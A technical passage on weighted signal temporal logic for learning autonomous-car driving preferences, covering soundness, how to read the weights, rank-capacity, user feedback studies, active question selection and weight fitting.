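For a single predicate, r and ρ are the same number. Negation flips the sign of both. For "and", which takes a minimum, suppose that r and ρ already agree in sign on each of the two parts. Multiplying a number by a positive weight doesn't change its sign. The minimum of two numbers is positive if both are positive, negative if at least one is negative, and zero otherwise, so its sign depends only on the signs of the parts. The same reasoning covers "or", which takes a maximum. "Always" and "eventually" are a minimum and a maximum over time, and "until" combines the two. So r and ρ agree in sign for every formula built from these operators.

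Whatever the weights, therefore, a trajectory that violates the formula scores zero or less, and one that satisfies it scores zero or more. The two can tie at zero, but no weights rank the violating trajectory higher.

The proof holds only if every weight is strictly positive. A zero weight on a violated clause would turn its negative margin into zero, removing the violation from the score. A tiny positive weight is safe in theory, but it can produce a score such as −0.0000001, which may fall within the solver's rounding tolerance. A designer should therefore set a lower limit on the weights. The minimum and maximum must also be exact. Some optimisation methods replace them with smooth approximations, and the approximation error can change the score's sign.

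Karagulle and colleagues compared this guarantee with the behaviour of two standard preference models in their stop-sign scenario. They trained the models on one participant's fifty choices between lawful approaches, then tested each on a hundred pairs of one lawful and one unlawful approach. A Bradley–Terry model chose the lawful approach in 40 per cent of the pairs and a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, in 31 per cent, both worse than chance. After the researchers added fifty lawful–unlawful pairs to the training data, the figures on the remaining fifty pairs rose to 87 and 100 per cent respectively. The WSTL score reached 100 per cent in both tests, as its construction guarantees. The support vector machine has no such guarantee, so it could still choose wrongly on another pair despite its perfect result on these fifty.

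Because WSTL is sound, it cannot learn a user's preference for a rolling stop over a full one, and it also loses any other information in that answer. The user may have chosen the rolling stop out of impatience, which would be useful to know when ranking full stops. But if a fitting method counts how many answers the weights reproduce, this answer adds zero to the count under any weights, so it has no effect on which weights are chosen.

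### One rule and four drives

Suppose the rule is "keep clearance and meet the deadline". For each drive, the clearance margin is how many metres the car kept beyond the required distance, and the deadline margin is how many seconds it had to spare.

| Drive | Clearance margin | Deadline margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 3 |
| C | −0.5 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 2 |

Drive C came half a metre too close and is unlawful. The score is the smaller of w₁ times the clearance margin and w₂ times the deadline margin. Dividing every score by w₁ does not affect the ranking, so only the ratio k = w₂/w₁ matters, and one can compare the smaller of clearance and k times deadline. At k = 1 the scores are 1 for A, 1.5 for B, −0.5 for C and 2 for D. As k grows, the ranking changes at three points, where two drives tie:

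| k | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| below 0.75 | B, D, A, C |
| 0.75 to 1.5 | D, B, A, C |
| 1.5 to 3 | D, A, B, C |
| above 3 | A, D, B, C |

C ranks last throughout, as soundness requires. A simple weighted sum of the margins would not guarantee this. With equal weights, C would have the highest sum, at 5.5, compared with 5 for A and D and 4.5 for B, because its six spare seconds outweigh its half-metre shortfall.

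### What a larger weight means

Among drives that satisfy the rule, a larger weight on one clause of an "and" makes that clause less likely to decide the ranking. Above k = 3, the top drive is A, which has the least time to spare, even though a large k weights the deadline heavily and might be expected to describe a user in a hurry. At k = 4, each spare second counts for as much as four metres of clearance. The weighted deadline margin is then no smaller than the clearance margin in any of the three lawful drives, so clearance decides the ranking.

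The effect reverses when the score is negative. C's score is −0.5 times w₁, so a larger clearance weight makes C's violation count as worse. This matters when every available option breaks a rule. The effect also reverses for lawful drives under "or" and "eventually". These operators take a maximum, so a larger weight on one alternative favours the drives that satisfy the rule through that alternative.

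This matters because WSTL's supporters present readable weights as one of its advantages. In their 2025 paper, Karagulle and colleagues write that each learned weight "provides direct interpretability" by measuring the relative importance of its part of the formula. They learned weights for a conjunction of five clauses from the finishing orders of past Formula 1 races at Monza. Excluding cars that retired or never started, they report starting position as the most important part, followed by lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and the number of laps completed. The thresholds are loose, with 20th on the grid or better counting as a satisfactory start, so most finishers probably satisfy every clause. If the researchers took a larger weight to mean greater importance, the true order of importance for these cars could be nearly the reverse of the one they report.

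Mehdipour and colleagues avoided this problem in the original version of WSTL. They scale the weights in an "and" to add up to 1, then multiply a positive margin by one minus its clause's weight and a negative margin by the weight itself. Raising a clause's weight therefore shrinks its positive margin, which makes the clause more likely to determine the score, and enlarges its violations. In the table below, the deadline has a weight of 0.8 and clearance a weight of 0.2 in both versions.

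| Drive | Product version (2024) | Original version (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The original version ranks B first, as a user who cares mostly about the deadline would, and the product version ranks A first. With two clauses, the designer can make either version produce exactly the same rankings of lawful drives as the other just by swapping the weights.

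With three or more clauses, the original version is less flexible than the product version. For three clauses, its multipliers each lie below 1 and always add up to 2, so none can be as large as the other two together. The limit is tighter for "always" over many time steps. If a user cares equally about ten of 21 steps, those ten have a multiplier of 0.9 and the rest have 1, so the multipliers barely differ. The product version allows any ratio between the multipliers, which makes it better suited to learning but harder to read.

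In *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yan and Julius (2021) found a different fault in the original version. With margins of 1, 3 and 3 and weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the weighted margins are 1, 1.5 and 1.5, so the clause with zero weight decides the score. They propose three principles for weights that express importance. A clause with zero weight should have no influence. If two clauses have equal margins, changing the margin of the one with the larger weight should affect the score more. Raising a margin should never lower the score.

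The product version meets only the third of these principles for lawful drives. A zero weight on one clause reduces every lawful drive's score to zero, and if two clauses have equal positive margins, the one with the smaller weight has all the influence.

Yan and Julius meet all three principles with a weighted average that emphasises small margins, but in an average a good margin can outweigh a violation. With equal weights and σ, the parameter that controls this emphasis, set to 1, C scores −0.49. If the deadline has 1,000 times the weight of clearance, C scores about 3.4 and beats B, which scores about 3.0. No other formula can avoid this if its score changes smoothly with the weights and a zero weight removes a clause's influence. A drive that violates only one clause then scores positive when that clause has zero weight, so it must also score positive at some small enough weight above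 zero. The first principle of Yan and Julius is therefore incompatible with soundness for all positive weights.

Individual weights in the product version are hard to interpret for two more reasons. Changing the units from metres to centimetres multiplies every clearance margin by 100, so the same preferences then need a clearance weight 100 times smaller. Weights at different levels of a formula also multiply each other. In the four-step example above, halving both weights of "and" and doubling all four weights of "eventually" leaves every score unchanged. A large weight at one level may therefore only offset small weights at lower levels.

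A more reliable way to explain a learned formula is to record which clause determines the score of each lawful drive. At k = 1, the deadline determines the scores of A and D, and clearance determines the score of B. At k = 4, clearance determines the scores of B and D, and the two clauses tie for A. These results do not depend on how the weights are split between levels, and they take the size of the margins into account.

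### Preferences that no weights can express

D ranks first or second among the lawful drives in all four of the example's rankings. It is the compromise, with more time to spare than A and more clearance than B. No weights can put it last, because A scores lower than D when the deadline determines D's score, and B scores lower when clearance does.

A user who prefers either a wide berth or an early arrival to a bit of each would rank A and B above D. WSTL cannot represent that ranking with this formula, even though all three drives are lawful. A weighted sum can rank some compromises last, such as a drive with margins of 2.5 and 1.5, but it is not sound.

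For any rule that joins two such predicates with "and", each pair of lawful drives changes order at most once as k grows from zero. Three drives form three pairs, so varying k can produce at most four of the six possible rankings. Ten drives form 45 pairs, so it can produce at most 46 of more than 3.6 million.

Whatever the formula, weights also cannot rank one drive below another if it has larger margins on every predicate at every time, because raising a margin never lowers the weighted score. If the stop-sign rule requires only that the car stop before the sign, a stop 3 metres short always outranks a stop 1 metre short. A user who prefers to stop close to the line, perhaps to see into the side road, cannot express that preference through the weights.

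The designer can fix this with a predicate that rewards stopping closer to the sign. The improved stop-sign rule from the previous section also requires the car to halt within 2 metres of the sign, so a car that stops g metres short has margins of g and 2 − g. If we consider only the stopping position, the smaller of w₁ · g and w₂ · (2 − g) is largest at g = 2w₂/(w₁ + w₂). Equal weights make 1 metre the preferred distance, and a w₁ three times as large as w₂ makes it half a metre. The weights can set the preferred distance anywhere between the sign and the 2-metre limit, but only because the rule limits the stopping position at both ends.

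### Rank-realizability and rank-capacity

In a September 2026 preprint, Karagulle and colleagues define two terms to describe which preferences a formula can express. A formula is rank-realizable over a set of d trajectories if, for each of the d! possible rankings without ties, some choice of positive weights produces that ranking. Its rank-capacity is the size of the largest set over which it is rank-realizable. One such set is enough, so the formula may be unable to produce some rankings of other sets of the same size.

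The clearance-and-deadline rule is rank-realizable over A and B, since either can come first, but not over A, B and D or any other set of three lawful drives. If no drive is better than another on both margins, the drive with the middle clearance also has the middle deadline margin, and it can never come last. Adding C also rules out rank-realizability. When a set mixes lawful and unlawful trajectories, the weights can at most produce every ranking within each group.

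Karagulle and colleagues illustrate the definitions with the formula (x ≥ 0) ∧ (y ≥ 0) and four signals, each a single point: s₁ = (8, 1/8), s₂ = (2, 1/2), s₃ = (1/2, 2) and s₄ = (1/8, 8). With k again standing for w₂/w₁, direct calculation gives six rankings out of 24, written here with the best signal first:

| k | Ranking |
|---|---|
| above 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 to 16 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 1 to 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
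| 1/4 to 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| below 1/16 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The preprint lists seven rankings. It wrongly omits 3, 2, 4, 1 and includes 3, 2, 1, 4 and 2, 3, 4, 1, which no weights produce. Signal 3 outranks signal 2 only if k is below 1, and signal 1 outranks signal 4 only if k is above 1, so the ranking 3, 2, 1, 4 would need both at once. The ranking 2, 3, 4, 1 reverses both comparisons, so it would also need k to be both above and below 1. The preprint's point that the formula can express only a minority of the rankings still holds.

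### Why repeating a rule can help

Writing the same rule twice with "or" between the copies does not change its meaning, because a trajectory satisfies "φ or φ" exactly when it satisfies φ. But each copy has its own weights, and the score is the larger of the two copies' scores. A trajectory can then rank highly by scoring well under either set of weights.

The user who dislikes compromises needs this. The first copy of the clearance-and-deadline rule could have weights of 1 for clearance and 4 for the deadline, which favours A. The second could have weights of 3 and 1.5, which favours B.

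| Drive | First copy | Second copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| B | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

D is now last among the lawful drives, and C is still negative. Lowering the second copy's weights to 2.5 and 1.25 reduces B's score to 3.75 and gives the other missing ranking, A, B, D. If the second copy's weights are tiny, the score behaves like the single rule's and produces the original four rankings. The doubled rule is therefore rank-realizable over A, B and D.

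Karagulle and colleagues use the same technique on their four signals. They choose weights for the two copies so that each signal's score equals its own adjustable number. Setting these numbers can then put the signals in any order. This method works if all four numbers lie between 1/4 and 1. The preprint allows values down to 1/8, but below 1/4 the scores can come out in the wrong order.

Joining the copies with "and" adds nothing here, because the score is then the smallest of four products, two involving x and two involving y. For lawful signals, only the smaller weight on x and the smaller weight on y can matter, so the four weights reduce to two. For a rule that joins its predicates with "or", the roles of "and" and "or" are reversed. Karagulle and colleagues found a rank-capacity of at least 2 for (s₁ ≥ 0) ∨ (s₂ ≥ 0), where s₁ and s₂ are now the two components of one signal. The bound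 stayed at 2 when they joined two copies with "or", and rose to 4 when they joined them with "and". Whether extra weights help therefore depends on where in the formula they go.

### Testing a formula on a set of trajectories

Checking rank-realizability by brute force means searching for weights for every possible ranking, and twelve trajectories have about 479 million. Karagulle and colleagues propose a shortcut based on what they call the critical path. Each trajectory's score comes from one predicate at one moment, multiplied by all the weights between that predicate and the top of the formula. Suppose some weights give every trajectory a score of exactly 1, and each score comes from a different predicate or moment. A small change to the weights used in one score should then raise or lower only that trajectory's score. Since all the scores start equal, such changes can put the trajectories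 in any order.

Drives A and B pass this test. With w₁ = 2/3 and w₂ = 1, both score 1, A because of the deadline and B because of clearance. Raising w₂ slightly puts A ahead, and raising w₁ slightly puts B ahead. D scores 2 at these weights, and no third predicate exists to control its score separately.

The search for such weights can be written as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables record which predicate and moment determine each score. Taking logarithms turns the products of weights into sums, which keeps the constraints linear. The program maximises the gap between the deciding values and all the others, and a positive gap is a certificate of rank-realizability. If the program finds no solution, the formula might still produce every ranking in some other way.

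The certificate also has a gap, because the preprint's proof assumes that one can adjust the weights behind each score independently. The preprint's example formula □[0,1](x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0) shows how this can fail. The formula has one weight for each of the two steps and one for each of the two predicates. Suppose each of four signals has a margin of 1 in a different combination of step and predicate, and a margin of 10 in the other three. If all weights are 1, each signal scores 1 because of a different combination, so the test succeeds. If the step weights are a and b and the predicate weights are u and v, the four scores are au, av, bu and bv for weights near 1.

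The product of the first and last of these equals the product of the middle two, so the first and last signals can't both outrank the middle two. Larger changes to the weights don't help, because they never reverse the order of the four products, so at least eight of the 24 rankings are impossible. The argument does hold if every predicate has its own weight at every step, and a designer who wants to rely on the certificate can write the formula's weights that way. These weights are still positive, so soundness is unaffected.

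Karagulle and colleagues tried the test on a robot navigation task. The robot starts in one corner of a 10-by-10 area and must visit one of two regions within 10 seconds, then reach a third region in the next 10 seconds. Throughout, it must avoid an unsafe square in the middle and stay inside the area. The researchers used random weights to generate twelve trajectories that satisfy this specification. The program found no solution for these trajectories, so the test did not certify the formula as rank-realizable over the set. They consider this unsurprising, since several of the trajectories are nearly identical and would be hard to rank in every possible order.

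They then let the program choose the signals as well as the weights, which tests rank-capacity. It found a set of 45 signals, the most it could handle within an hour, so they conclude that the formula's rank-capacity is at least 45. This is well above twelve, but it is weak evidence that the formula suits real users. The signals may jump from place to place, because the program did not have to choose ones a robot could follow, and the result depends on the same assumption about independent weights. It would be more useful to a designer to test the formula on lawful trajectories that the actual system can produce and that people can tell apart.

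A formula that fails the test may not need repair. Rank-realizability requires that a formula be able to produce every possible ranking, including many that perhaps no user holds. If hardly anyone prefers both extremes to the compromise, the simple clearance-and-deadline rule may be good enough. Adding a second copy of the rule would double the number of weights, which can be learned only from the user's answers.

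## Asking people what they prefer

A designer has to infer users' weights from feedback that is easy to give, because few people know how many metres of clearance they would give up to arrive a second earlier. The designer also has to ask for as little feedback as possible, because giving it takes time and people get tired.

### Forms of feedback

| Form | What it reveals | What it costs the person | How it misleads |
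|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Which of two drives is better, but not by how much | Watching two drives per answer | People must choose even if they see no difference |
| Ranking | The order of several drives | Keeping all of them in mind | One misplaced drive makes several pairs wrong |
| Demonstration | A complete drive, including details nobody thought to ask about | Time, equipment and driving skill | People may not want to be driven the way they drive |
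| Correction | Where the current behaviour is wrong, and in which direction | Little effort, but constant attention | Silence looks like approval |
| Plain language | Reasons and conditions | A sentence or two | Words are vague, and people describe only what they notice |

A ranking provides more information from each drive a person watches. Ordering five drives gives their preference in all ten pairs, whereas finding the same order through separate comparisons can take seven answers. But the ten pairs are not independent evidence, because a user who mistakenly puts their favourite last gets four of them wrong. The 2025 method of Karagulle and colleagues can learn from rankings and demonstrations as well as pairs.

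People can correct the car while they ride, by changing a setting or pressing the brake, but their reason is often unclear. A passenger who brakes may dislike the car's driving style or may have seen a child that the car missed. A designer who treats all braking as a preference could overlook a fault in the safety system.

Plain language is the most direct way to give reasons. Someone who says "Leave more room for cyclists" identifies a situation and which way the behaviour should change, which might take many comparisons to establish.

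### Drivers and passengers

Most car users can already drive, so they could teach an autonomous car by demonstration. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want the style they demonstrate. Fifteen students drove a simulated route and returned later to ride as passengers in four styles: defensive, aggressive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed jitter in the steering so that participants would not recognise their own driving.

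On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, although they thought they were choosing their own. On each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they had rated most like their own driving, but 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their actual style. A user who asks for a car that "drives like me" may therefore want one that drives more defensively than they do.

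Adding a fixed amount of caution to each demonstration would not solve the problem. In one task, a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, and several participants left more room in their demonstrations than the defensive car did. The average choice on that task was less cautious than the average demonstration, though the difference was not significant. One participant, watching a replay of their own drive, said it left more room than they would have.

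Later studies also found that people want to be driven more calmly than they drive themselves. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, had 32 people ride along rural roads in a simulator with a moving cabin. Average satisfaction was 8.3 out of 10 for a passive style that accelerated gently and moved away from oncoming traffic, 7.9 for a style that kept to the middle of the lane, 7.0 for a replay of the participant's own driving and 5.7 for a sporty style. In a university survey of 352 people, reported by Insurance Journal (2021), most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving.

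In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people adjusted an automated car's settings on a simulated highway. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had driven themselves and left larger gaps. It also kept closer to the middle of the lane, but this may reflect the controller more than their preferences, since lane position was not among the listed settings.

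The three simulator studies had only 61 participants in total, none of whom was in real danger or had a real reason to hurry. The studies are still good evidence against relying on demonstrations alone, because their results agree despite different methods.

### How the situation matters

Haselberger's participants also rated how relaxed they felt during the ride. Rain made the passive and sporty styles less relaxing, and oncoming traffic made every style except the passive one less relaxing. The average order of the four styles stayed the same in all conditions, so the study is stronger evidence that comfort depends on the situation than that preferences do. However, the passive style's lead over the lane-centred style fell from 0.42 points on a dry road to 0.02 in rain, so the order may well have changed for some participants.

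Basu and colleagues found that the gap between people's own driving style and the one they preferred depended on the task. A designer should therefore be wary of using weights learned at a stop sign for overtaking.

The study by Haselberger and colleagues also shows a limit of plain-language feedback. Only 15 per cent of participants noticed clear differences in how the styles reacted to oncoming traffic, and 20 per cent noticed none. Yet their relaxation ratings differed between the styles, so people may respond to something they could not have asked for in words.

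### Which drives to show

In both driving studies that Karagulle and colleagues published in 2024, participants saw only drives that satisfied the formula. Soundness already ranks every lawful drive above every unlawful one, so no participant's answer can change that order. Showing a rolling stop would also suggest to users that they can choose one. But the designer never finds out how many users want unlawful driving, and those users may switch the system off.

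Users must also be able to tell the two drives apart, or they will answer more or less at random. In the first of these studies, Karagulle and colleagues required the Euclidean distance between the two drives' signals, taken over the whole recording, to exceed a threshold for each of the fifty pairs. They set the threshold by hand at the point where differences became hard to see.

Euclidean distance is only a rough guide to what people notice. A short, hard press of the brakes adds little to the distance, but a passenger would feel it. Starting the same gentle stop two seconds later can add a lot, because the positions and speeds differ for many time steps.

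### Choosing the next question

Fifty comparisons are a lot to ask, and the designer learns little from many of them because earlier answers already make the result predictable. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore use active learning, choosing each question based on the answers so far.

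The software first draws a finite set of candidate weights at random and treats them as equally probable. It computes every drive's weighted robustness under every candidate in advance, so even a complicated formula does not slow down the session. For each candidate, it uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the difference between the two drives' weighted robustness into a probability for each possible answer. After each answer, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer under that candidate, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

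Candidates could gain or lose probability just because their weights are large. In the clearance-and-deadline example with both weights equal to 1, drive D scores 2 and drive B scores 1.5, so the model predicts that the user will choose D 62 per cent of the time. Multiplying both weights by 4 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the prediction to 88 per cent. The method therefore scales up the weights at the top of the formula until, for every candidate and every pair, the higher-scoring drive has a probability of at least 1 − u. The designer chooses u to reflect how unreliable the user's answers may be on close calls.

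To choose a question, the software calculates the expected information gain of each remaining pair, which is how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about the weights on average. The gain is low if the probable candidates all predict the same answer. It is also low if they all rate the two options almost equally, because the answer would then be mostly chance. The most useful pairs are those for which probable candidates strongly predict different answers.

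### A worked example

Suppose k, the ratio of the deadline weight to the clearance weight, has four candidate values, and the user compares the lawful drives A, B and D. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that 90 per cent of the time the user gives the answer their weights imply, however close the scores are.

| k | Ranking | Start | After "A over B" | After "D over A" | After "D over B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
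| 0.5 | B, D, A | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.01 |
| 1 | D, B, A | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.09 |
| 2 | D, A, B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 4 | A, D, B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

The best first question is whether the user prefers A or B, because two candidates predict each answer. Its expected gain is 0.53 bits, compared with 0.41 for either of the other pairs, on which the candidates split three to one. When the user chooses A, the software multiplies the probabilities of k = 2 and k = 4 by 0.9 and those of the other two by 0.1. This gives 0.225 for each of the first two and 0.025 for each of the others, and dividing by the sum of all four, 0.5, gives 0.45 and 0.05.

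The two leading candidates, k = 2 and k = 4, predict different choices between A and D, so asking about that pair now has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. Asking about D and B would gain only 0.12 bits, since both candidates predict D. The user chooses D over A, which leaves k = 2 with a probability of 0.75. If the user also chooses D over B, that probability rises to 0.81. No pairs are left after that, so reaching 99 per cent would take more drives or repeated questions.

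Suppose instead that a user whose true ratio is 2 makes a mistake on the first question and chooses B over A, then answers the other two correctly. The software then assigns a probability of 0.81 to k = 1 and only 0.09 to the true value. The mistake does little harm if the car needs only the user's favourite drive, because D ranks first under both values. It matters more if D is impossible and the car has to choose between A and B.

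### What the theory guarantees

The method of Karagulle and colleagues stops when one candidate reaches a chosen probability, the user has answered a number of questions set by the designer, or no pairs remain. No theorem in the paper limits how many questions a user may need. However, the printed algorithm joins the conditions for continuing with "or", so it would stop only when all three limits had been reached.

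According to the paper's theorem, the most probable candidate agrees with the candidate that matches the most answers on at least a fraction 1 − log(1 − u)/log(u) of the questions asked. For u = 0.36, the value in the human study, this is 56 per cent, so after 12 questions the two could still disagree on five.

The proof also assumes that some candidate matches every answer, but there may be no such candidate if the user is inconsistent. The bound can then fail, because the candidate that matches the most answers may have given almost no probability to an answer it doesn't match. Bayes' rule would rank that candidate very low.

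### The study and its results

The researchers first tested the method on simulated users who never made mistakes and whose true weights were among the candidates. For drives past a pedestrian crossing, the method needed a median of 10 questions to identify those weights with 99 per cent confidence, compared with 25.5 when the software picked pairs at random. For overtaking on a highway, the figures were 10 and 24. Some runs at the crossing needed far more questions, which raised the average there to 18.

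A real person's true weights will usually not be among the candidates. When the simulated user's weights were not among them, the learned weights agreed with that user on 88 per cent of all pairs at the crossing and 83 per cent for overtaking. A confidence of 99 per cent therefore means only that one candidate is much more probable than the others under the model, and all the candidates may still fit the user imperfectly.

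The human study had 11 participants and, after the researchers discarded one person's overtaking data, 21 completed cases. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 lawful drives for each scenario, following simple prompts such as "aggressive" or "cautious". The crossing formula required the car to stay at least two metres from the pedestrian and to come to a full stop. The researchers also included limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) that any reasonable drive meets, to give the weights more quantities for representing preferences.

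Participants sat in the simulator's cabin, watched two drives in turn, replayed them if they wished and chose one. The session ended after 12 questions, or earlier if a candidate reached 99 per cent, and took less than 20 minutes per scenario. Participants then compared the drive that the learned weights ranked first with the lowest-ranked drive, the middle-ranked one and a random one.

The learned weights matched 94 per cent of the answers used to learn them and 79 per cent of the new answers. In cases where confidence had passed the threshold, they matched 86 per cent of the new answers. Confidence stayed below the threshold in four cases, and in three of those the weights matched at most one of the three new answers.

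Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the method learned something about these people in a dozen questions. But it was tested on only 63 new answers, and a third of them compared the predicted best drive with the predicted worst, which should be an easy test. The human study also had no comparison group that answered randomly chosen questions, so the evidence that active questioning saves effort comes from the simulations.

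The researchers switched off the simulator's motion for the study, so participants could see the drives but not feel them. Passengers mainly feel acceleration and jerk, two of the quantities in the crossing formula, so the learned weights may describe how people like a drive to look rather than feel.

In the question records from six participants, the software tended to choose pairs with clearly different signals. It never paired drives 0 and 2, which kept a similar distance from the pedestrian over time. Under one participant's learned weights, however, drive 0 ranked second and drive 2 eleventh. Karagulle and colleagues take this as a sign that temporal logic captures more than Euclidean distance does. The difference in ranking could also come from an error in the weights, since none of the six compared the two drives directly.

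### Inconsistent answers

In their fixed-question study, Karagulle and colleagues measured participants' consistency by asking them all fifty stop-sign questions twice. Every method they tried was worse at predicting new answers from less consistent participants. In their experience, even fifty pairs could be overwhelming, so fatigue may have caused some of the inconsistency.

A changed answer can also mean that the user likes both drives equally. Offering "no preference" as a third answer would help distinguish indifference from carelessness. Replays don't seem to be a reliable sign of hesitation. In the active study, one participant asked for five replays at the crossing and another asked for none, and the learned weights matched every answer from both.

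The choice of u determines how much a wrong answer affects the result. If u is close to zero, the model assumes people almost never make mistakes, so a single wrong answer practically eliminates the right candidate. In the simulations, small values also led to overfitting, with learned weights that matched nearly all the answers given but predicted the remaining pairs poorly. Larger values avoided this but eventually required more questions, and the researchers settled on a range from 0.32 to 0.46.

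The active method never repeats a pair, so it can't check whether a user is consistent. A designer could use two or three of the 12 questions to repeat earlier pairs, spaced far enough apart that the user doesn't remember the first answer. If the user's answers change on pairs whose two options look very different, giving the user a break is probably more useful than asking another question.

### When to stop and when to ask again

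A threshold of 99 per cent for a single candidate can be stricter than necessary, because different weights often lead to the same choice. In the worked example, k = 2 has a probability of 0.75 after two answers, but k = 1 also ranks D first, so the probability that D is the user's favourite is 0.83. After the third answer it rises to 0.90. A designer who only needs to know which drive is best could apply the threshold to this probability instead and stop sooner.

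People's reactions to automated driving seem fairly stable over time. *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* reports correlations of 0.62 to 0.82 between participants' discomfort ratings on different occasions, so people who were more uneasy than others at first tended to remain so. These correlations don't rule out a general change, because they would be just as high if everyone had relaxed by the same amount. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people may become comfortable with a more aggressive style as they come to trust the technology.

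Asking users when something has changed is therefore more useful than giving them a yearly questionnaire. The designer needs new answers if the formula gains or loses a clause, because the old weights apply to the old formula. The designer also has good reason to ask when a new kind of situation arises or a user keeps correcting the car in the same direction.

If the formula is the same, the software can reuse the old probabilities by averaging them with equal ones. In the worked example, this would reduce the probability of k = 2 from 0.81 to 0.53 and raise each of the others to between 0.13 and 0.17. A user whose taste has not changed would then need only a few answers to confirm it, and one whose taste has changed would need fewer answers to correct the software than if it had kept last year's probabilities unchanged.

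## Fitting the weights to the answers

The designer records a user's answers as a list of pairs, each with a preferred drive and a rejected one. Fitting means finding weights that give the preferred drive the higher weighted robustness in as many pairs as possible. In their 2024 paper, Karagulle and colleagues start with the goal of ordering every pair correctly. They relax it because no weights can satisfy every answer if users contradict themselves, prefer an unlawful drive or hold a preference that the formula can't express.

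### Why the search is hard

The clearance-and-deadline rule scores a drive by the smaller of its clearance margin and k times its deadline margin. The difficulty arises even here, where k is the only number to find. Suppose a user who dislikes compromises prefers A to D, B to D and A to B.

| k | Ranking | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.75 | B, D, A | 1 |
| 0.75 to 1.5 | D, B, A | 0 |
| 1.5 to 3 | D, A, B | 1 |
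| above 3 | A, D, B | 2 |

The number of correct answers changes only at the borders between ranges, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for adjusting k. A search that starts at k = 0.5 and accepts only improvements gets stuck, because moving into the next range loses its one correct answer. The maximum is two correct answers out of three, which requires k above 3.

Longer formulas add two more difficulties. Several layers of minimum and maximum select the single margin that sets each score, and small changes to the weights can switch the score to a different margin. Weights at different levels also multiply each other. Standard solvers can handle a WSTL formula with known weights as a set of linear constraints with some whole-number variables, but when the weights are unknown, the constraints contain products of unknowns and the problem becomes much harder.

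### Why weights between 0 and 1 are enough

Weights have no upper limit, but Karagulle and colleagues prove that the search can ignore weights above 1. Dividing an inner operator's weights by the largest of them, and multiplying the weight directly above by the same amount, leaves every score unchanged. Repeating this from the innermost operators outwards brings all the inner weights down to 1 or less. The outermost operator's weights can then be divided by the largest of them, which divides every score by the same positive number and so keeps the ranking the same.

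In the paper's four-step example, "and" has the weights 1 and 2, and "eventually" has the weights 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2. Dividing the "and" weights by 2 gives 0.5 and 1, and doubling the "eventually" weights gives 3, 0.6, 6 and 2.4. Dividing the doubled weights by 6 then gives 0.5, 0.1, 1 and 0.4. Every signal now has a sixth of its former score, so the signals stay in the same order.

The proof requires that weights can be arbitrarily close to zero. A designer who sets a lower limit above zero, which is sensible for numerical reasons, also limits the ratio between weights. With weights between 0.5 and 1, for example, k can't exceed 2, so drive A can never come first. Karagulle and colleagues (2025) cite the theorem for ranges with any lower limit, but it covers only a lower limit of zero.

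### Random sampling

The simplest method draws many sets of weights at random between 0 and 1, counts how many answers each set predicts correctly, and keeps the best set. In the 2024 study, Karagulle and colleagues used 1,000 draws.

Several draws often tie for the most correct answers, and some of them give the two drives in a pair nearly equal scores. If a user prefers A to B, D to A and D to B, every k between 1.5 and 3 gets all three answers right. At k = 1.55, though, A scores 1.55 and B scores 1.5, so a controller that aims for a high score would hardly distinguish them. Karagulle and colleagues therefore look for weights that separate the two drives in each pair by more than 5 per cent of the range between the highest and lowest scores. The value k = 1.55 fails this condition because the gap between A and B is about 3 per cent of the range, while k = 2 meets it with a smallest gap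 of 33 per cent.

Sampling works well if good weights are common. With two weights, one draw in six gives a k above 3, so twenty draws would include at least one such k about 97 per cent of the time. With more weights, the right combination can be rare. If a user's preferences require ten particular weights all to be below 0.5, only one draw in 1,024 qualifies. In that case, 1,000 draws all miss about 38 per cent of the time, and the designer cannot tell from the result whether this has happened.

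### Gradient descent with softened operators

Gradient descent starts with some weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most reduces a loss, a number measuring how badly they fit. The loss needs a useful slope, so Karagulle and colleagues replace the count with a sum over the pairs of

1 / (1 + exp(M(r⁺ − r⁻ − ε))),

where r⁺ is the preferred drive's score and r⁻ is the other drive's. With a large M, this is close to 0 for a correctly ordered pair and close to 1 for a wrongly ordered one, but it changes smoothly between the two. The small shift ε discourages ties. A second term in the loss discourages the weights from growing much beyond their starting size.

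The minimum and maximum also need softening. An exact maximum passes the slope to only one of its inputs, so most weights would receive no adjustment. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), on which Karagulle and colleagues base their software, gives a common replacement for the maximum of x₁, …, xₙ:

Σ xᵢ exp(βxᵢ) / Σ exp(βxᵢ).

This is a weighted average that favours the larger values. At β = 0 it is the ordinary mean, and as β grows it approaches the true maximum.

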